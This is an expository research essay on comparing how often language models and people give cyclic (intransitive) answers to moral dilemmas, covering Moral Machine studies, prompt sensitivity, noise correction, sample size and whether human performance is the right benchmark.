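The largest comparisons use the Moral Machine, whose dilemmas about a self-driving car have drawn about 40 million answers from people around the world. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) wrote 460 dilemmas of this kind, translated them into 107 languages and gave them to 19 models in both orders. They calculated how often each model spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, young over old, fit over unfit, and high status over low. They measured the distance between these six shares and the human ones, which could be at most 2.45. Only three models, all from the Llama 3 family, came within 0.6.

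This distance measures agreement with a crowd, so a model can score badly on it by being consistent. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from people, mainly because its preferences were close to all-or-nothing. For example, it always spared humans over pets, while people's answers varied.

Suppose that 75% of people's answers favour x over y, 75% favour y over z, and 75% favour x over z. A model that always follows the ranking xyz will never give a cycle, but it will differ from people by 25 percentage points on every pair. A model that matches the 75% exactly and draws each answer independently will give a cycle 19% of the times it answers all three questions. Developers who bring a model's answer rates closer to people's could therefore increase its cycle rate.

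In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 scenarios each. Takemoto also measured how far the models' choices were from people's by comparing the average effect of nine characteristics on the choice. A model ten times as large was typically about 21% closer to people. Reasoning models were also closer to people than other models were, and this difference was greatest among small models.

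Takemoto also found that larger models differed less from one another in their distance from people, and describes this as more reliable moral judgment. But models that are equally close to people can still contradict themselves, because the method averages choices over thousands of scenarios and contradictory answers can cancel out. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people using the same kind of averages, so it has the same limitation.

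These agreement scores may depend on the prompt. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg tested this with the Moral Machine and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". Jin and colleagues found more stability when they reworded questions in 14 languages for two Llama 3 models. The models gave the same answer to at least four of five paraphrases for 75.9% of questions. Choosing answers by coin flip would produce this much agreement for 37.5% of questions.

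Answers to any two of the paraphrases matched about 81% of the time, so changing the wording changed about 19% of answers. If an experimenter worded each question in a triad differently, and the changes behaved like independent errors of equal frequency, these errors alone would make about 9.5% of triads cyclic. The Moral Machine data do not include people's answers to the same paraphrases, so there is no matching human figure.

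### Repeated answers from people and models

No study from 2026 seems to report how consistent both individual people and individual models are on the same moral pairs. Some recent work covers only people or only models, or measures something related.

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave moral dilemmas from Reddit to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Across three runs, the models gave inconsistent judgments 4–13% of the time. Superficial edits to a dilemma changed 7.5% of judgments, while telling the same story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

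People's answers vary by similar amounts. In the kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people changed their answers to controversial questions around 10–18% of the time on average, which overlaps with the models' 4–13%. Either people or models could therefore look steadier, depending on the questions. The kidney studies also changed the order of presentation between sessions, whereas the models were rerun without such changes. Most of the Reddit dilemmas call for a verdict on someone's conduct, not a choice between two options, so the answers to them cannot form a cycle.

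*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that models' style of argument is much more uniform than people's. The experimenters graded explanations by Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying general principles. Every model had a correlation above 0.90 across six dilemmas, compared with a typical human value well below 0.60. However, a model could argue at the same stage every time and still make cyclic choices.

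*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet dilemmas from earlier human studies with the original wording, options and rating scales. The paper kept this format for its main analysis, although a model might favour an option because of its position or label, and examined those biases separately. Even when the questions are identical, a layout that affects models more than people can make their answers differ for reasons unrelated to morality.

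### How the method of asking changes the cycle rate

The format usually forces both people and models to choose, even between options they regard as equal. In the experiment by Wasson and colleagues, Gemini sometimes gave some probability to replies such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. The instructions told it to reply with only a number, so it may still have regarded some options as equal.

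The order of the options can change the cycle rate of a respondent with a position bias. Someone who always picks the first option has a cycle rate of 25% when the experimenter shuffles the order within each pair, but zero when the options always follow a fixed order such as x, y, z, because x then beats y and z, and y beats z.

Repeating questions reduces noise. Suppose a respondent has a fixed ranking but errs on 10% of answers. If she answers each question once, 9% of her triads will be cyclic. Taking the majority of three answers to each question lowers this to 2.7%. First-token probabilities show which answer a model is more likely to give without repeated sampling, so a model with the same ranking and error rate would have no cyclic triads.

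Memory can also hide inconsistency. A person who guesses the first two answers in a triad, remembers them and makes the third fit will never give a cycle. Experimenters separate related questions to reduce this effect, but they cannot rule it out. Models that receive each question in a separate prompt cannot see their earlier answers. Song and colleagues suggest testing models with a history of their own choices, which would show whether the models use it to stay consistent.

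Researchers often exclude inattentive people from human studies, which usually lowers the cycle rate. In model studies, they more often lose individual answers. In the study by Jin and colleagues, GPT-3 refused 12.1% of questions, and newer models refused more. If 12.1% of answers were missing at random, only 68% of triads would have all three answers. Models tended to refuse questions on sensitive subjects such as gender, so the remaining triads may not be typical.

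The table gives the likely effect of each difference when everything else is the same.

| Difference | People | Language models | Effect on the measured cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Usually forced to choose, though some surveys allow "no preference" | Usually forced to choose | Forced choice raises it if respondents break ties at random |
| Order of options | Often shuffled | Shuffled, or both orders scored separately or together | Shuffling moves it towards 25% for respondents with a strong position bias; combining both orders can raise or lower it |
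| Repetition | One answer, or the majority of several | One random draw, or the more probable answer | Using the majority or the more probable answer usually lowers it |
| Memory of earlier answers | Possible, especially in a short session | None with separate prompts | Memory lowers it if respondents try to be consistent |
| Reasoning time | Usually enough to think | None in first-token tests | Reasoning probably lowers it, but there is little evidence for difficult moral choices |
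| Exclusions | People who fail attention or quality checks | Refusals and unusable replies | Removing careless people usually lowers it; dropping refusals can raise or lower it |

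## When a model's cycle rate counts as worse than human

About 7% of triads were cyclic when students in Kiel chose between health prospects, and *LFQA-HP-1M* gives a rate of 15.3% for the language model Gemini-2.5. Someone might conclude that the model is less coherent than people. That inference needs more than the two percentages. It also assumes that:

- people and the model compared the same items
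- the researchers asked and scored both in the same way
- they compared the right units, such as one model with one person
- they allowed for answer noise
- human performance is a fitting standard

Here the inference fails immediately, because the students were choosing between lives with and without migraines, while Gemini was judging long answers to questions.

### Checking the premises

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes that people do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Even then, the items may not be equally new to both. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a University of Alabama at Birmingham publication, models have already learned the moral test questions that human experts developed, so researchers need new ones. Wasson and colleagues took their vignettes from a 2015 collection with published ratings of wrongness. A model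 that had learned those ratings could avoid every cycle by following them.

Items can also be too easy to separate people from models. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a consistency index with a maximum of 1, better than people in comparable experiments. But each choice involved only two goods, and there were few budgets, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-3.5 would have done on harder choices.

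The way questions are asked and answers are scored, such as forcing a choice or using first-token probabilities, can raise or lower a cycle rate even when coherence is the same. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's argument that task performance may not reflect underlying ability, because people and machines take the task under different conditions.

The unit of comparison also affects the sample size. A thousand runs of one model are repeated answers from a single respondent, so they support conclusions about that model but not about language models in general.

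### Four meanings of "worse"

A model's cycles could be worse than people's in four ways, each of which requires different data.

| Meaning | What researchers need |
|---|---|
| A higher raw cycle rate | One pass through the questions |
| A higher rate after subtracting the noise-only rate | Some repeated questions |
| Cycles that recur on every asking | Several passes through each triad |
| Cycles on cases where people have none | Repeated answers from many people to the same triads |

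The meanings can conflict. Suppose 7% of people's triads are cyclic and their retest disagreement is 16%. Noise alone would make about 8% of triads cyclic, half the retest disagreement, so people show no excess. Now suppose a model answers the same questions identically every time, but 4% of its triads are cyclic.

| Measure | People | Model | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cycle rate | 7% | 4% | People |
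| Noise-only cycle rate | 8% | 0% | |
| Excess over noise | None | 4 percentage points | Model |
| Same cycle on two askings | About 0.5% | 4% | Model |

The 0.5% is the rate at which noise alone would make a person repeat a cycle. Someone who asks three related questions once is less likely to get cyclic answers from this model than from a randomly chosen person. But for 4% of triads, no ranking explains the model's answers even when it is asked repeatedly, while the people may all have rankings that they apply carelessly.

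The example does not show whether the model has cycles where people have none, because that depends on which triads make up the 4%. It would be alarming if a model gave a cycle on torturing a prisoner, telling a white lie and arriving late for lunch, even if its overall rate were very low. A cycle among three nearly equal harms would be much less surprising. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) recommends comparing patterns of error to learn whether models and people do a task the same way, and here knowing which triads are cyclic is more informative than knowing the overall rate.

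"None" needs a careful definition, because if 100 people each have a 7% chance of giving a cycle on a triad, at least one almost certainly will. If researchers count only people who give the same cycle twice, noise at the level in the example would still produce at least one such person on about 42% of triads. Requiring the same cycle three times reduces this to about 4%. Even if none of the 100 people meets that standard, up to about 3% of the population might.

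### How the verdict could change

The comparison after subtracting noise depends heavily on how people's retest disagreement is spread across the pairs in a triad. Suppose the 16% average comes from 22% disagreement on each of the two close pairs and 4% on the distant pair. By the full formula, noise would then make only 3.1% of triads cyclic, leaving people with an excess of 3.9 percentage points, almost the same as the model's 4. We therefore cannot tell from the average disagreement rate alone whether people's cycles are just noise.

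Simple subtraction also favours noisy respondents. Errors can create cycles, but they can also hide a stable one. Let R be the observed cycle rate, N the noise-only rate and s the share of triads on which the respondent has a stable cyclic preference. If all pairs have the same error rate, a stable cycle produces cyclic answers on only 1 − 3N of passes, so

R = (1 − s)N + s(1 − 3N)

and therefore

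s = (R − N) / (1 − 4N)

If people's raw rate were 11% instead of 7%, the formula would give s = 0.03/0.68 = 4.4%, slightly more than the model's 4%. Subtracting the 8% for noise without dividing by 0.68 would leave only 3%, which is less than the model's rate. If a respondent guesses every answer, N is 25% and the denominator is zero, because the answers contain no information about stable preferences.

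The verdict on the model depends on whether a relabelled prompt counts as the same question. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that models' responses were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". Suppose the model in the example always gives the same answer to an identical prompt but changes 8% of its answers when the labels change. If those changes behave like independent errors, the expected cycle rate is 4%, and the model has no excess either. Its cycles would recur whenever someone repeated the exact prompts, but most would disappear under other labels.

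Repeating the exact prompt shows how the model will behave if a company's software always uses the same template. Varying the labels and wording shows whether the cycle comes from the moral comparison itself or from one way of presenting it.

### Where the model falls among people

Individuals can differ widely from the human average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed two gamble experiments. Among loops in which the method could establish every preference, the share of a person's loops that were cyclic ranged from 2% to 40% in the first experiment, with an average of 19% and a median of 20%. In the second, it ranged from 0% to 50%, with an average of 14% and a median of 9%. A respondent with a rate of 12% would be below the average in both experiments, but more cyclic than most people in the second.

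The share of people with a lower cycle rate than the model is therefore more informative than whether the model falls within the human range. The range is a very weak standard, since a model with a rate of 45% would meet it in the second experiment. Sampling more people makes the estimated share more precise. If a model had a higher cycle rate than all 28 people in a random sample, up to about 10% of the population could still have higher rates.

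Noise also makes people look more different than they are. Suppose everyone has a ranking of seven harms and the error rate implied by 16% retest disagreement. Their cycle rates from a single pass would average 8%, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, even though they are equally consistent. A model's rate varies much less by chance if it comes from many runs, so the model would tend to look ordinary. Researchers can avoid this by giving the model the same number of passes as each person, or by using repeated passes to estimate each person's underlying rate.

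*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that claims of "human-level" performance depend on which people are sampled as well as on the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits a general claim about people, but triage nurses are a better comparison for a model that would help decide which emergency patients to treat first.

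Nurses also use the Emergency Severity Index, described by Pokharel and colleagues, to assign each patient to one of five levels of urgency. Patients can tie, but the resulting ranking cannot contain cycles. A nurse who compares patients in pairs without the index might give cyclic answers that would never occur at work. If the hospital would use the model's pairwise judgments directly, the fair comparison is with nurses using the index, whose cycle rate is zero by design.

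### How much data the comparison needs

Triads share pairs, so researchers cannot treat them as independent observations. With seven items, each answer belongs to five of the 35 triads. If a respondent has one ranking and changes 16% of her answers on a retest, the variance in her number of cyclic triads is about 2.5 times what it would be if the triads were independent. Her 35 triads are about as informative as 14 independent ones. The problem is worse on longer lists. With 50 items and the same rate of changed answers, 19,600 triads are only about as informative as 1,100 independent ones.

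Resampling by item accounts for the answers that triads share. The analyst repeatedly draws items, or whole sets of items, at random with replacement, recalculates the human and model cycle rates, and records how much the difference between them varies. Drawing people at random in the same way accounts for the uncertainty from the human sample. Resampling individual triads would ignore the shared answers and make the result look too precise.

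GPT-5.2's results in the experiment by Wasson and colleagues show how much the choice of items can matter. Both of its cycles came from the same three vignettes in one of the six blocks. If an analyst resampled the blocks, about a third of the draws would leave that block out and give GPT-5.2 a cycle rate of zero. The 95% interval around its published rate of 0.5% would run from 0% to 1.4%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because six blocks are too few for reliable resampling.

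Researchers should also report the smallest difference they could have detected. Suppose a study uses 20 sets of seven harms, and the gap between the model's rate and the human average has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points from set to set. The standard error of the average gap is 5/√20, or 1.1 points. At the usual 5% significance level, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, or 3.1 points. The gap between 7% and 4% in the example is slightly smaller than that. With six sets, the smallest detectable difference rises to at least 5.7 points, while detecting a one-point difference would take nearly 200 sets. Recruiting more people would help only a little once most of the uncertainty comes from the items.

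No single person could answer that many questions, so each would answer only some of them. Pokharel and colleagues show that a random selection of pairs gives an unbiased estimate of the cycle rate if only triads with all three answers are counted. But this leaves many answers unused. Twenty sets of seven harms contain 420 pairs and 700 triads. A person who answers a random half of the pairs completes about 88 triads on average, while a person who answers every pair in ten of the sets completes 350.

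To show that a model is as consistent as people, researchers should choose a margin in advance, perhaps two percentage points, and check whether the whole confidence interval for the model's cycle rate minus the human rate lies below it. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough. If the model's rate is one point higher than people's, with an interval from −2 to 4, the difference is not significant, but it could be either above or below the two-point margin.

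Regenwetter and colleagues argue that any claim that an individual violates transitivity "requires evidence beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a sensible rule for psychologists deciding whether to reject a theory of choice, but a hospital considering a model has less reason to give it the benefit of the doubt and could reasonably require evidence that the model's cycle rate is low.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, has requirements that would also suit moral comparisons. Developers should report how many people took part, how they were recruited, how long they had, how uncertain the human result is, and how the human test differed from the AI test. If a human comparison would be inappropriate, developers should explain why and give readers another way to interpret the score, such as results from earlier models.

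### Whether people are the right standard

The number of questions a widely used model answers does not by itself justify a stricter standard. A thousand doctors who together answered as many questions as the model in the example would produce more cycles, since their rate is 7% and the model's is 4%. The better argument is that the model repeats the same cycles. A patient whose doctor gives an inconsistent answer may get a different one from another doctor, but if every hospital uses the same model, a second opinion will contain the same contradiction.

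Pokharel and colleagues make a related argument about housing and emergency care. When pairwise judgments contain cycles, people's places in the final ranking depend partly on how the ranking method happens to break those cycles. They argue that this arbitrariness matters morally when a single system makes many decisions, and that it can persist even if the system passes standard tests of fairness between groups.

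Repeated cycles are also easier to exploit. *Revealed Rationality* cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showing that intransitive preferences in language models can be used to build money pumps. Someone who finds a stable cycle can exploit it repeatedly, which is much harder when cycles come from random errors. But a developer who finds one can correct it for every user, whereas nobody can correct the scattered errors of a thousand doctors in one step. Together, these points support a stricter standard for recurring cycles, especially where decisions are important and hard to reverse, but not for the raw cycle rate.

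Some recurring cycles may not be mistakes. Rachels and Temkin defend cyclic judgments about spectrum sequences, and a developer who trained a model to avoid these cycles would have to choose which judgment to drop. It makes sense to report spectrum cases separately, because a high cycle rate on them is compatible with a defensible moral view, while the same rate on ordinary comparisons would be hard to defend.

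Song and colleagues leave open whether developers should enforce transitivity. Enforcing it might make recommendations seem more reliable, but it could also make a system inflexible without helping its users.

According to Wasson and colleagues, Haas and colleagues propose that widely used models should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Requiring a model to keep one fixed ranking in every conversation conflicts with this moral pluralism. It may also be a stricter standard than people meet, since the Bayesian comparison in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* favoured rankings that vary from one answer to the next. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* warns that treating a model's preferences as a single function could average over coherent rankings that different users might endorse.

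A model can still avoid cycles by keeping to one ranking within each conversation. *Revealed Rationality* suggests testing this by giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and checking its consistency within that role. For example, a model could put the worst-off patients first when advising one hospital and prioritize saving the most lives when advising another. But assigning roles may create problems. In a 2025 study by Wen, which *Revealed Rationality* cites, giving models expert roles made their choices violate GARP more often.

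Researchers also need to distinguish reasonable changes of ranking from arbitrary ones. In an example from the work of Haas and colleagues, described in UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week does not affect whether deceit is acceptable. If a model's ranking changes because of the party, its answers with and without the party should be scored separately. A change because of the day of the week should count against the model.

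A model with no cycles could still rank harms terribly. For example, a model that ranked harms by the alphabetical order of their descriptions would be perfectly transitive. Standardized tools for prioritising homeless households and emergency patients never produce cyclic rankings either, but Pokharel and colleagues note that these tools have well-documented limitations, including racial bias and weak predictive validity. Wasson and colleagues also point out that a model whose choices fit a ranking may have produced them by a process with no moral content.

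A low cycle rate could become even less informative if developers start to train for it. *Revealed Rationality* proposes penalising models during training when their choices violate axioms of rational choice. It emphasises that the penalty would not replace other tests, because the axioms do not restrict which objective the model pursues. A model trained this way might rarely contradict itself but still follow a ranking that almost everyone would reject.
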